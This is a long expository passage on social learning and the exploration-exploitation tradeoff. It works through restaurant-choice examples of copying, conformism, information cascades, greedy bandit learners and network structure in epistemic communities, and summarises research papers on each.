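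| Exploration rate *μ* | Wait for a discovery that spreads, 100 diners | Share at the better restaurant in the long run, very large town |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,200 rounds | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 220 rounds | 99% |
| 0.01 | about 22 rounds | 91% |

We calculated these results ourselves, again for disappointment rates of 50% and 55%. At *μ* = 0.1 the town can't get stuck, but only 61% of its diners are at the better restaurant, because random switching moves people between restaurants faster than their slight preference can sort them. An exploration rate is too high when it is comparable to the difference in quality between the options, here five percentage points. With fifty restaurants instead of two, exploring would do more harm because nearly every random trial would be a bad dinner.

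If the options never change, a town could explore a lot at first and then stop. Computer scientists do this in simulated annealing, a search method that lowers the exploration rate over time. If quality keeps changing, the town needs to keep exploring. In *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Mintz and Fu (2022) modelled a population whose best behaviour moves back and forth at a regular pace. When the best behaviour moved slowly, an intermediate exploration rate was best, and the best rate fell as the movement became slower still. When it moved very fast, hardly exploring was best, presumably because a discovery was out of date before it could spread.

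### Exploration among conformists

A little exploration doesn't move conformists off the worse option. In the very large town with *g* = 2 and *a* = 2, the better restaurant needs a third of the diners to take over. If everyone starts at the worse restaurant and 10% of choices are random, random choice sends 5% of diners to the better one each round, and its share settles at 5.6%. By our calculation, the exploration rate has to exceed about 23% for the share to pass the threshold. At that rate the better restaurant ends up with 88% of the diners, who could then stop exploring without the town returning to the worse one.

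Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Opinion Dynamics*, proved a similar contrast for *N* agents who all start on the worse of two options. At each step, one random agent adopts the better option with probability *α* and otherwise looks at her neighbours. If she copies one of them at random, everyone has the better option after at most about (2/*α*) · ln *N* rounds, with high probability. For 100 agents and *α* = 0.1, this bound is about 92 rounds.

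If she instead follows the majority of her neighbours and *α* is below one half, the expected time grows exponentially with the smallest number of neighbours that any agent has. While most agents are on the worse option, only the direct adopters have the better one, so its share stays near *α*. With 100 agents who all see one another and *α* = 0.1, about ten have the better option at any time, and the rest follow only if that number reaches about fifty by chance. The chance of that at any given moment is about 5 in 10^24 (our calculation).

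Agents who never change their minds also keep an option from disappearing, but they don't necessarily end a lock-in. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated 100 agents choosing between two equally good options. Twenty agents were permanently committed to each option, and the other 60 followed the majority-of-three rule. About 87% of those 60 stayed on one option for long periods, then the group switched to the other by chance and stayed there for a long time.

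### A copying rule that finds the best option

The main positive result concerns agents who copy in proportion to popularity, explore a little and react weakly to quality. Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017), in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, study *N* individuals who choose among *m* options over *T* rounds. In each round, option *j* is good with a fixed probability *η_j*, which nobody knows. In the restaurant town, a kitchen has good nights and bad nights, and the best restaurant has the most good nights. Each individual goes through two steps every round:

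- Sampling: with probability *μ* she considers an option picked at random. Otherwise she considers one in proportion to its current popularity, which she can do by looking at what one random adopter chose.
- Adopting: she sees whether that option is good this round. If it is, she adopts it with probability *β*, and if it isn't, with the smaller probability 1 − *β*. If she doesn't adopt it, she sits the round out.

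Nobody remembers past quality. Suppose 1,000 diners split evenly between two restaurants, *β* is 0.6, and only the first is good tonight. Of the 500 who consider the first, 300 adopt it, and of the 500 who consider the second, 200 do. The ratio of the first restaurant's adopters to the second's has gone from 1 to 1.5, which is *β*/(1 − *β*). It goes back to 1 if only the second is good the next night, and it doesn't change on nights when both are good or both are bad.

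Apart from the effects of exploration and chance, the ratio therefore depends only on how many more good nights one restaurant has had than the other. The crowd's choices reflect this history even though no individual keeps track of it. Celis and colleagues show that a very large population carries out a version of the multiplicative weights method, an algorithm in which a single decision maker keeps a score for every option and multiplies it by a fixed factor after each good result.

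They measure performance by regret: the probability that the best option is good, minus the average probability that an adopter's option is good. Write *δ* for ln(*β*/(1 − *β*)), which measures how strongly people react to the latest signal. For a very large population, the average regret after *T* rounds is at most

ln *m* / (*δT*) + *δ* + 6*μ*/*δ*.

The first term is the regret from finding out which option is best, and it shrinks with time. The second comes from reacting to good and bad luck, so weaker reactions lower regret in the long run but slow learning. The third comes from exploring. If 6*μ* is at most *δ*², and *T* is at least ln *m*/*δ*², each term is at most *δ* and regret is at most 3*δ*. The best option's average share is then at least 1 − 3*δ*/(*η*_1 − *η*_2), where *η*_1 and *η*_2 belong to the best and second-best options.

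For a finite population the bound is 6*δ*. It requires *β* to be between 1/2 and about 0.73, the same limits on *μ* and *T*, and a population of roughly *m*^(1/*δ*²) or more. A finite population follows the infinite one closely only for a short time, because the possible gap between them grows about fivefold every round. Celis and colleagues therefore divide time into periods and start a new comparison at the beginning of each. Exploration becomes essential to the proof here, because the best option must still have some users when a new period begins, and exploration ensures this. They say the role of *μ* is to keep the population from getting stuck on a bad option.

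The bound is weak for any population that could exist. Choosing at random between two options gives a regret of at most one half, so the bound of 6*δ* is better only if *δ* is below 1/12. Individuals would then adopt an option with probability 52% after a good signal and 48% after a bad one, and the population would need about 2^144 members, or 2 × 10^43. The theorem's exact condition is even stricter.

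The rule probably does much better than the bound guarantees. For example, if two restaurants are good on 80% and 50% of nights, with *β* = 0.6 and *μ* = 0.01, we estimate that about 95% of adopters in a very large town would be at the better one in the long run. The bound guarantees nothing in this case because 3*δ* is above 1. Celis and colleagues point to earlier work that fitted a special case of the model to the decisions of amateur investors on an online platform.

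Two features of the set-up make the result look better than it might be in practice. Regret counts only people who adopt an option, and with *β* near one half, about half the population adopts nothing in each round. Everyone who considers an option also gets the same signal about it before committing, whereas a diner might have to eat a bad dinner to learn that the kitchen was having a bad night.

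### Can copiers do without exploration?

Agents who copy and never explore can still settle on the best option if every option starts with many users. In the model from *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning* (Lazarsfeld and Alistarh, 2023), each agent looks at one random agent per round and switches to that agent's option with a probability proportional to the payoff it just gave. If the options start with equal numbers of users, are few compared with the population, and have average payoffs that don't change, everyone is on the best option within about 2√*N* · ln *N* rounds, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. For 10,000 agents, that is about 1,800 rounds. Total regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on how long the process runs, whereas the bound of Celis and colleagues allows a constant loss in every round.

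This agrees with the takeover formula, in which the worse option hardly ever wins from an even split in a large population. But the final state is absorbing: once everybody is on one option, the population stays there. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh also prove that if payoffs can change in the most unfavourable way, regret can grow in proportion to time once the process has run for roughly √*N* rounds, as one would expect if everybody is on one option by then and it goes bad. In the model of Celis and colleagues, by contrast, every inferior option keeps a few users as long as *μ* is above zero. Those users do worse than the rest while nothing changes, but only they could notice if another option became the best. Celis and colleagues left changing quality as an open question.

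The rule also works when agents have poor information about what others do. In *A Distributed Privacy-Preserving Learning Dynamics in General Social Networks* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), agents randomly altered their reported choices to protect their privacy, then shared them over a network where each agent saw only some of the reports. With enough agents, the population still converged on the best option.

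### What it takes to lock in

Lock-in is permanent only if nobody ever chooses an option that no one else is using. This follows from the absorbing states and holds however much better the alternative is. With any exploration, the population eventually escapes, and for proportional copiers the waiting time is inversely proportional to *N* · *μ*. Ten diners with *g* = 1.1 and *μ* = 0.0001 would wait about 13,500 rounds, or 260 years of weekly dinners, so lock-in can be effectively permanent for small groups that rarely explore.

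Proportional copiers who don't explore settle on the worse option mainly when the better one starts with few users. From the takeover formula, the chance of this in a large population is about *g*^(−*i*). To keep it below 5%, the better option needs about 300 initial users if *g* is 1.01, 32 if *g* is 1.1 and five if *g* is 2. A new option that is only slightly better therefore needs many people to adopt it at about the same time.

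Conformists lock onto the worse option whenever the better option's share is below *s**, however many people use it at first. With *g* = 2 and *a* = 2, 300 initial users are enough in a town of 600 but far too few in a town of 10,000. Exploration frees a locked-in town only if people explore often enough to push the better option's share above *s**, or if the town is small enough for the share to cross *s** by chance.

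## Why agents who share information can still stop exploring

The copiers in the previous section reason very little. They follow a neighbour or react to their last meal, and a restaurant that loses all its customers disappears from view. People who think carefully do better, and they do better still in a town where everybody can look up every past dinner. But in both cases, people can stop learning while the better restaurant stands empty.

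### A cascade, diner by diner

Suppose two restaurants open on the same day, one at the harbour and one at the mill, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Diners arrive one at a time. Each has a private tip that names the better restaurant with probability 2/3, independently of the other tips. She sees where all earlier diners went but not their tips, and she correctly works out which restaurant is more likely to be better. If the evidence is balanced, she follows her own tip. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this kind in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

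Ann, the first diner, follows her tip, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If his own tip agrees, he joins her, and if it disagrees, the two tips cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his tip too.

Suppose Ann and Bob both chose the harbour and Carol's tip favours the mill. She counts two tips for the harbour and one for the mill, so she goes to the harbour. She would have gone there with the opposite tip as well, so Dan can't learn her tip from her choice. Like Carol, he has only Ann's and Bob's choices and his own tip to go on, so he and everyone after him reason the same way.

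If Ann and Bob had chosen differently, their tips would have cancelled and Carol would have been in Ann's position. The first restaurant to get two customers ahead therefore wins everybody. A pair of diners both have the right tip with probability 4/9 and both have the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split and the next pair starts again. The chance that the town settles on the worse restaurant is

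(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

A diner who relied only on her own tip would be wrong one time in three, so watching others helps. But if the first hundred diners had published their tips, the majority of those tips would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand (our calculation). A cascade starts within the first five pairs of diners 98% of the time, so the town uses few of the tips its diners have.

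Carol's reasoning is correct. If she followed her tip to the mill, she would choose correctly with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. Later diners would gain from learning her tip, but she would do worse on average, just as a diner who searches makes a sacrifice for a discovery that others then copy.

The odds in favour of the harbour are 4 to 1 when Carol arrives and still 4 to 1 when it has 3,000 customers, because only the first two choices carried any information. Cascades are therefore fragile. If a newspaper printed one more tip in favour of the mill, the next diner with a mill tip would face balanced evidence and go there. Even a suspicion that the better restaurant has changed can break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case where, after a hundred diners, there is a 10% chance that the better restaurant is chosen again at random. The better restaurant changes 5% of the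 time, but the crowd switches a little over 9% of the time, because diners start using their own tips again and can fall into a new cascade.

Small changes to the set-up affect how often the crowd is wrong. If diners toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, their choices reveal less, and by the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues the crowd is wrong two times in seven instead of one in five. A diner who overrates her own tip would never toss the coin, so a little overconfidence can help those behind her. Slightly better information for one diner can make the crowd wrong more often. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's tip is right 68% of the time, while other tips are right two thirds of the time. Bob then follows Ann whatever his own tip is, as does everybody else, and the crowd is wrong 32% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a court that guarded against this. According to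 the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority.

Cascades also depend on choices being coarse. If diners could show how confident they were, for example by how much they spent, each choice would usually reveal something about the tip behind it. Banerjee's model is an exception because only one option in its continuous range has any value. A diner who thinks an earlier choice may have been exactly right therefore does better to repeat it than to move slightly toward her own tip.

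### Tips of unlimited strength

In 2000, the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen found the main way out of wrong cascades by studying tips of varying strength. Private signals are bounded if there is a limit to how strongly any of them can favour one option. They are unbounded if, for any degree of certainty short of complete, some diners get a stronger tip. As Bikhchandani and colleagues report the result, agents eventually learn which option is better if and only if signals are unbounded.

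Suppose each tip is a score *s* between 0 and 1, and high scores favour the harbour. If scores have density 1/2 + *s* when the harbour is better and 3/2 − *s* when the mill is, even a score of 1 is only three times as likely when the harbour is better. Once the crowd's evidence exceeds 3 to 1, no single tip can outweigh it. If the densities are 2*s* and 2 − 2*s* instead, a score of 0.999 is 999 times as likely when the harbour is better, and the ratio grows without limit as *s* approaches 1.

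With this second kind of tip, suppose the crowd is at the harbour and the odds are 99 to 1 that the harbour is better, but the mill is actually better. A diner goes to the mill only if her score is below 0.01. By our calculation, about one diner in 50 has such a score if the mill is better, and one in 10,000 if the harbour is. Everybody can work this out, so when a single diner walks past the crowd to the mill, the odds change from 99 to 1 for the harbour to about 2 to 1 for the mill, and others soon follow her.

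This escape may take a very long time. Each diner who joins the crowd makes the odds slightly more extreme, so later diners need a rarer tip to leave. The expected time until the crowd is permanently right can be finite or infinite, depending on how common very strong tips are. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that very slow learning may look the same as none, and that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong tips from an absence of them. If diners have to pay even a little for tips, they eventually stop buying them, however strong the tips might be.

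### When everyone can see every dinner

Publishing the tips would end the problem in the cascade model. Suppose instead that diners have no private tips and the town keeps a public record of every dinner and whether it was good. Each diner reads the record and greedily chooses the restaurant with the best average.

Suppose the harbour restaurant is good on 60% of nights and the mill on 50%, and one person has tried each. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the harbour dinner was bad and the mill dinner was good, so the harbour's average is 0 and the mill's is 1. The mill's average will soon fall to about 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because its record includes a good dinner. The harbour's average stays at 0 because nobody goes there again, even though it is the better restaurant.

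The town can also get stuck at the worse restaurant if both first dinners are bad, which again happens with probability 0.2. Diners then choose at random until one restaurant serves a good dinner, and everyone stays with it. That restaurant is the mill five times out of eleven. Counting both cases, the town stays at the worse restaurant forever at least 29% of the time (our calculation).

The town can abandon the harbour even after ten trials of each restaurant. The chance that all ten harbour dinners are bad is only about one in 10,000, but greedy diners can give up on the harbour after a less extreme run of bad luck. For example, they never return if only four of its first ten dinners are good and the mill's average never falls that low. We calculate that the town permanently abandons the harbour about one time in ten.

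Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that this happens generally. In their model, each agent chooses once between two arms after seeing the full history, which starts with *N*₀ trials of each arm. They allow for agents who don't simply compare averages. An agent gives each arm a score, which can be any number between

average − √(*η*/*n*) and average + √(*η*/*n*),

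where *n* is the number of times anyone has tried the arm, and chooses the arm with the higher score. The number *η* measures how far agents may depart from the record. With *η* = 0 they are exactly greedy. If *Δ* is the difference between the arms' success rates, the probability that no agent ever chooses the better arm is at least

*C* · √((1 + *η*)/*N*₀) · e^(−*c*(*η* + *N*₀*Δ*²)),

where *C* and *c* are positive constants that depend on how close the success rates may be to 0 or 1. The theorem requires enough initial trials for the range of scores to be fairly narrow. With fewer, a similar result holds under mild conditions, but a limited number of agents may try the better arm before everyone gives up on it.

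The formula does not depend on the number of agents, so a larger population is no safer. Expected losses grow in proportion to the population, whereas a good bandit algorithm's losses grow only with the logarithm of the population. More initial trials help, but the bound for greedy agents falls only as 1/√*N*₀ as long as *N*₀ is small compared with 1/*Δ*² (100 for our two restaurants).

The proof uses the same two chance events as the example. The better arm's initial average has to be a little too low, and the worse arm's average has to stay above that value forever. An average changes less as trials accumulate, so if the worse arm's average doesn't fall that low early on, it probably never will.

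### Biases and beliefs

The range of scores covers many ways in which people depart from strict averages. Agents may be optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain options, like or dislike risk, give more weight to recent dinners, or favour one restaurant for no reason. They may also choose partly at random, for example by picking each restaurant with roughly the probability that it is the better one, which psychologists call probability matching. Different agents may have different biases. The failure theorem applies to all these cases as long as *η* stays fixed while the population grows.

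Pessimists do badly at every level of pessimism. They mark an option down for being uncertain, and an abandoned option stays uncertain, so their bias makes them even less likely to return to it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the bound for pessimists is the same as for greedy agents, even if some pessimists are much more pessimistic than others.

Optimism is the bias that helps agents keep exploring. An optimist scores each arm at the top of its range, so she goes back to a place with few trials and a mediocre record because it might be better than it looks. If everyone has the same optimism *η*, the share of dinners lost to permanent failure shrinks exponentially as *η* increases. A small share of optimists, arriving at random, can also be enough. They try the better arm until its record is clear, and the others then switch to it because the record is public. The loss from waiting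 for the optimists is inversely proportional to their share but does not grow with the population.

Banihashem and colleagues show that agents can stop exploring even if they start from sensible beliefs and update them correctly, rather than relying on averages. Suppose all agents share the same beliefs about the two arms, those beliefs match the distribution from which the arms' qualities are drawn, and each agent picks the arm with the higher expected payoff. If arm 1's expected payoff is initially higher by *D*, then with probability at least *D* nobody ever tries arm 2.

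Agents start with an estimate, *D*, of how much better arm 1 is than arm 2. If their beliefs are accurate and they update them correctly, new information does not change this estimate on average, so its average over all possible histories stays at *D*. This remains true if we stop tracking each history when someone first tries arm 2. Agents try arm 2 only when the estimate has dropped to zero or below, so in those histories the last tracked estimate is at most zero. In the histories where nobody ever tries arm 2, the estimate is at most 1, because success rates lie between 0 and 1. The average can be *D* only if the probability that nobody ever tries arm 2 is at least *D*.

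So if diners expect the harbour to be good on 60% of nights and the mill on 50%, there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever eats at the mill. This is a problem because it can happen even when the mill is better. If the qualities of the two restaurants are unrelated, diners decide to avoid the mill based only on dinners at the harbour, so the mill is still as likely to be excellent as it was at the start.

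### Agents who choose more than once

Each agent in these models chooses only once, so she can't use what she learns. Someone who will eat out several times has a selfish reason to explore, and if every visitor explored a little, together they might learn enough to find the best restaurant. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* tests this idea with agents who each make a short run of *m* choices before the next agent arrives. They could be customers who shop several times, or people who try several prompts on an AI system and share the results. Each agent has correct beliefs and chooses the best plan for her own run.

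Agents who share information can still settle on the worse option. Suppose everyone knows that the harbour restaurant is good on 60% of nights. Nobody has tried the mill, and diners think every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so they expect 50%. Each diner wants as many good dinners for herself as possible. We calculated the best plans for this example by working backwards from the last dinner. A diner with up to three dinners never tries the mill, because she has too little time to benefit from a discovery. A diner with four or five dinners does try it, but if her first dinner there is bad, everyone's estimate falls to one third, and neither she nor anybody after her goes back. If the mill is good on 80% of nights, there is a one in five chance that the town abandons it this way.

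The theorem holds for runs of any fixed length and for agents who care about their total payoff, their best result, their worst result, or any other measure that doesn't depend on the order of results. If each choice takes a little effort and agents can skip a turn, there is a positive probability that one arm is better by a clear margin but all agents together choose it only a limited number of times. Losses then grow in proportion to the number of agents.

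The proof concerns an agent with *m* choices, who can see at most *m* − 1 successes from the arm before her last choice. If even that many wouldn't make the arm look better than its rival, she has no reason to try it. The next agent begins with the same record, so she doesn't try it either, and the arm never gets the trials that would restore its reputation.

A longer run makes agents more willing to explore. The proved lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with *m*, but it is not known how fast the actual probability shrinks. An agent who lived forever and cared enough about the future could eventually find the best arm alone.

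The failure also depends on agents losing something when they explore. Suppose agents care only about their best result, face no penalty for choosing and can't skip a turn. After one success, an agent's later results make no difference to her, so she may as well choose at random. These random choices are enough for the population to find the better arm.

### Problems that greedy choice can solve

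Greedy agents can succeed if they can learn about the other options by trying one. Suppose diners know that the success rates of the two restaurants add up to 110%, perhaps because two cooks of known ability swap between them during the week. Diners who keep going to the mill will learn that it is good on 50% of nights, work out that the harbour is good on 60%, and switch.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when agents who share information get stuck on an inferior arm. The paper assumes that agents know a finite list of possible descriptions of the arms, one of which is true, and always choose the best arm under the description that best fits the record. A decoy is a false description that names an inferior arm as the best but gives that arm's payoff correctly. Agents who believe a decoy choose the inferior arm and get the payoff they expected,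 so nothing ever corrects their belief.

In the original example, the true description is 60% for the harbour and 50% for the mill. A description with 40% for the harbour and the same 50% for the mill is a decoy. If the rates must add up to 110%, that description isn't on the list, and there is no decoy.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy agents find the best arm in the long run, whatever the initial data, if and only if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy and each arm starts with a single trial, the agents have a positive but possibly very small probability of getting stuck on it forever. When there is no decoy, learning an inferior arm's average reward is enough to rule it out. Greedy agents are therefore guaranteed to succeed only on problems that are easy for almost any reasonable method, including ones that explore.

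Most structures that researchers study do have decoys. Suppose a cook can use much or little garlic and much or little chilli, and the quality of a dish is the sum of the two effects. Much garlic actually adds 0.5 and much chilli adds 0.2, while using little of either subtracts the same amount. A dish with much garlic and little chilli therefore scores 0.3, and the best dish, with much of both, scores 0.7. But the cook might believe that much garlic adds 0.2 and much chilli subtracts 0.1. She would then think that much garlic and little chilli makes the best dish and expect it to score 0.3, so every dish she serves matches her prediction.

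This is a linear bandit, a problem in which payoffs are weighted sums of features. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all linear bandits have a decoy, as do almost all problems in which similar options must have similar payoffs. In the second kind of problem, people at a mediocre restaurant may believe that restaurants get worse in every direction from theirs.

Differences between people can remove the decoys. If diners have varied circumstances that affect what each restaurant is worth to them, and the effects add up in a known way, they will make varied choices for their own benefit. Together these choices reveal how much each circumstance matters, so greedy diners learn this without meaning to explore. This works only if the circumstances vary enough for every restaurant, and it also depends on the additive structure. If diners know only that similar people enjoy similar restaurants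 to a similar degree, decoys are common again. Banihashem and colleagues mention another exception, a town with so many nearly perfect restaurants that settling on one of them loses little.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Computer scientists have a standard remedy, the upper confidence bound rule. It turns optimism into a procedure. For each arm, take the average payoff so far and add a bonus that depends on how little the arm has been tried:

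average + √(*η*/*n*).

The agent then chooses the arm with the highest total, counting any total above 1 as 1, since no restaurant can be good on more than 100% of nights. Unlike ordinary optimism, this requires *η* to grow with the logarithm of the number of choices. Banihashem and colleagues describe the best-known version, UCB1, as extreme optimism.

Suppose a million diners follow this rule with *η* = ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, and the record starts with one bad dinner at the harbour and one good one at the mill. The harbour's bonus is so large that its total counts as 1. The mill's average soon settles near 0.5, and its bonus shrinks with each dinner. After about 55 dinners, the mill's total has fallen below 1, so the next diner goes to the harbour. From then on, diners return to whichever restaurant has been tried too few times for its record.

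After roughly 1,300 dinners at the mill, its bonus no longer covers the gap of 0.1 between the two restaurants, and the diners stop going there. By our calculation, the town loses about 130 good dinners out of a million. Greedy diners who start with one trial of each restaurant lose at least 29,000 on average, because they have a 29% chance of staying at the mill forever.

The rule works for a town that agrees to follow it, but no individual diner has a reason to, because she would have to eat at a restaurant with a worse record to produce information that mostly benefits others. A town therefore needs some people who are naturally optimistic, or someone who can steer diners' choices. Banihashem and colleagues cite research on how a review platform could do this, either by paying customers to try neglected products or by making recommendations while withholding part of the history.

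This version of the rule also assumes that each restaurant's quality stays fixed. In a restless bandit, where quality changes, it would still treat dinners from ten years ago as evidence about tonight. The town would have to discount old dinners, as the winning strategy in Rendell's tournament discounted old information, so that a neglected restaurant's bonus grew again.

### When copying corrects a mistake

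In the cases so far, agents stopped exploring because of others' choices. Agents can also stop too soon on their own, and copying may then lead them to explore again.

Suppose a cautious restaurant always serves a decent dinner, worth 0.5. An adventurous one serves a dinner worth 1 on 60% of nights and a dinner worth 0 on the rest, so it is better on average, at 0.6. A diner who relies on her own experience starts at the adventurous restaurant and keeps going as long as her average there is at least 0.5. Once she has had more bad dinners than good ones, she switches to the cautious restaurant and never learns anything more about the adventurous one. By the standard gambler's ruin formula, the probability that she eventually gives up the better restaurant is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

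Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People avoid an option after bad luck with it, so their false impression lasts. If they have good luck they return to it, and further experience corrects an impression that was too favourable. The bias is strongest against risky options because they produce more early disappointments.

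Jerker Denrell and Gaël Le Mens have argued that other people can change what a person learns by influencing which options she tries again. Suppose each diner in the example copies a randomly chosen neighbour at one dinner in five and otherwise follows her own record. In a large town, at least a third of the diners never give up on the adventurous restaurant, so a diner who has given up on it goes back, on average, at least once in fifteen dinners. Each return is more likely to be good than bad, and her record eventually recovers. By this argument, which is our own, almost everybody ends up preferring the better restaurant. If diners copied at every dinner, their records would have no influence, and the town would drift to one restaurant or the other by chance.

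Conformist copying is riskier because it helps only while the better option is popular. If everyone starts at the adventurous restaurant, 60% of diners still prefer it after one dinner there, 50% after three and 46% after five (our calculation). Conformists who start copying early would keep the majority there, but if they start after most diners have come to prefer the other restaurant, copying would reinforce the mistake.

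Still, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) found in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* that conformist influence can lead people to take more favourable risks. They analysed a model and ran interactive experiments with 585 people who chose repeatedly and learned from the results. Many participants were biased against these risks when they relied on their own experience, but conformity could counteract that bias rather than amplify it.

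Copying helps here because each diner has her own record and her bad luck is independent of the others', so while most are wrong, many are right and can be copied. A shared record would make mistakes rarer. If 100 diners each ate once at the adventurous restaurant and pooled the results, we calculate that the chance of the town ever giving it up would be under 4% instead of two thirds. But if the town did give it up, there would be nobody left to copy, because everyone would have drawn the same conclusion from the same record.

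## How the network of who sees whom changes the outcome

People who all rely on the same record make the same mistakes. If they see only a few others' results, a run of bad dinners at one restaurant puts off only those who hear about it. Some researchers have therefore argued that limiting what agents see of one another keeps the group trying several options for longer and makes lock-in less likely. But this limit also slows the spread of good news.

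### Researchers who give up too soon

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman tested this idea for scientists, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Medical researchers know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse, and only using the new one produces evidence about it. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, and updates her belief correctly. If everyone goes back to the old treatment, no more evidence about the new one arrives and the group is stuck with the old one.

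In Zollman's example, four researchers initially give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. It is in fact better, but only the last two try it, and both get results that are more likely if it is worse (60%) than if it is better (40%). If all four share their results, even the most optimistic puts the chance at 46%, and nobody uses the new treatment again. This happens 16% of the time in the first round alone. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own results, she would have put the chance at 56% and kept using the treatment.

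We extended the example to later rounds with results of the same strength. Four researchers who share everything eventually abandon the better treatment 44% of the time. If the two who try it never saw each other's results, both would abandon it only 30% of the time, because each would need her own run of unlucky results.

There is also a simple estimate for a complete network, in which everybody sees everybody (the argument is our own). Since all members have the same evidence, the group abandons the new treatment when its most optimistic member does, which is when her belief falls to one half. Suppose she starts at *x*. With probability 1 − *x* the treatment is worse, and then she is bound to reach one half eventually. At one half, the treatment is as likely to be better as worse, so the probability that it is better and she gives up on it must also be 1 − *x*. Given that it is better,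 she therefore gives up with probability (1 − *x*)/*x*. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and evidence arrives in small amounts, averaging over the most optimistic of *N* researchers gives a failure rate of about

1/(*N* − 1).

That is 11% for ten researchers and 1% for 100.

Zollman simulated each network 10,000 times and compared the complete network with the cycle, a ring in which researchers see only the two people next to them. The cycle was more likely to settle on the better treatment at every size he tried, up to about ten researchers, where it succeeded more than 95% of the time. When the complete network settled on the better treatment, it did so in far fewer rounds.

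He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. In groups of six, the chance of success ranged from just over 80% to almost 90%, and the average time to success ranged from under 400 rounds to more than 1,200. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. It didn't matter whether some researchers had many more links than others. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in a complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it one round later.

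### How hard the problem has to be

In these simulations the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher tries her treatment 1,000 times per round. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other values. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. This happens because misleading results become rare. By our calculation, the chance that 1,000 trials of the better treatment produce fewer than 500 successes is about 46% if it works 50.1% of the time, but only about 5% if it works 52.5% of the time. The advantage was also larger when researchers collected less data per round.

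Larger groups also gained less from a sparse network. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle succeeded 100% of the time but took 1,977. That is a long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point. If an average of a tenth of the researchers used the worse treatment during those 1,977 rounds, we calculate that the cycle would need more than 20,000 rounds to make up for the delay.

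Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the safety of large groups to the amount of data they collect in each round. Our estimate of the failure rate, 1/(*N* − 1), leaves out the amount of data and still comes close to their result (1.0% against their 0.88%), so most of the safety seems to come from the spread of starting beliefs. A group of 100 almost certainly has someone who is very optimistic about the new treatment and keeps using it. In the failure theorem of Banihashem and colleagues, larger populations get no such protection because the agents' optimism has a fixed limit, however many agents there are.

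Exploration can also reverse the effect of the network. Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld (2016) modelled eight agents who usually chose the option with the best average so far but sometimes tried the other one. The worse option always paid 0, while the better one paid 1 on average but varied widely. Agents earned more in the cycle when they rarely explored, and more in the complete network when they explored a lot. Rosenstock and colleagues found the same contrast between exploration rates of 5% and 35%, and both differences shrank when the better option was more clearly better. If agents explore anyway, a sparse network isn't needed to keep them trying an unpopular option, and it only slows learning.

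They conclude that a group with a hard problem has better remedies than ignoring good data. It could include more stubborn or exploratory members, or demand more evidence before anyone drops an option. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity matters little when problems are easy, but points out that individuals left to themselves may explore too little, which is the free-riding problem again. A sparse network avoids this problem because each researcher uses the treatment she believes in.

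Zollman wrote in 2010, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining two remedies, limited information and extreme starting beliefs, keeps disagreement going too long and is worse than using either alone. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compared network density with community size, the strength of starting beliefs, adaptive ways of learning, and weak ties between groups. Reducing contact was only one way to improve accuracy, and the gains often required a lot of resources.

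### Searching a rugged landscape

Many problems have far more than two options, and similar options tend to have similar payoffs. A cook who changes one ingredient at a time may arrive at a dish that no single change improves, although a completely different dish would be better. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which height is payoff, and call it rugged if it has many peaks. A network is efficient if news takes few steps to get from one person to another.

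Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents solving problems with many local optima and concluded that networks that spread information more efficiently do worse in the long run. A good solution spreads quickly, so all the agents adopt it and miss better ones.

Mason and Watts (2012) tested this with people and found the opposite. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes their experiment. Groups of 16 spent 15 rounds searching a two-dimensional map with hidden payoffs, and each player saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The experiment used eight networks, and groups earned more when the average distance between players in the network was shorter. He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the games and found that each extra step of average distance was associated with a payoff 4.65 points lower. This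 result is less certain than the number of games suggests, because there were only eight networks. The *p*-value was 0.01 when they counted every game separately and 0.08 when they averaged the games for each network.

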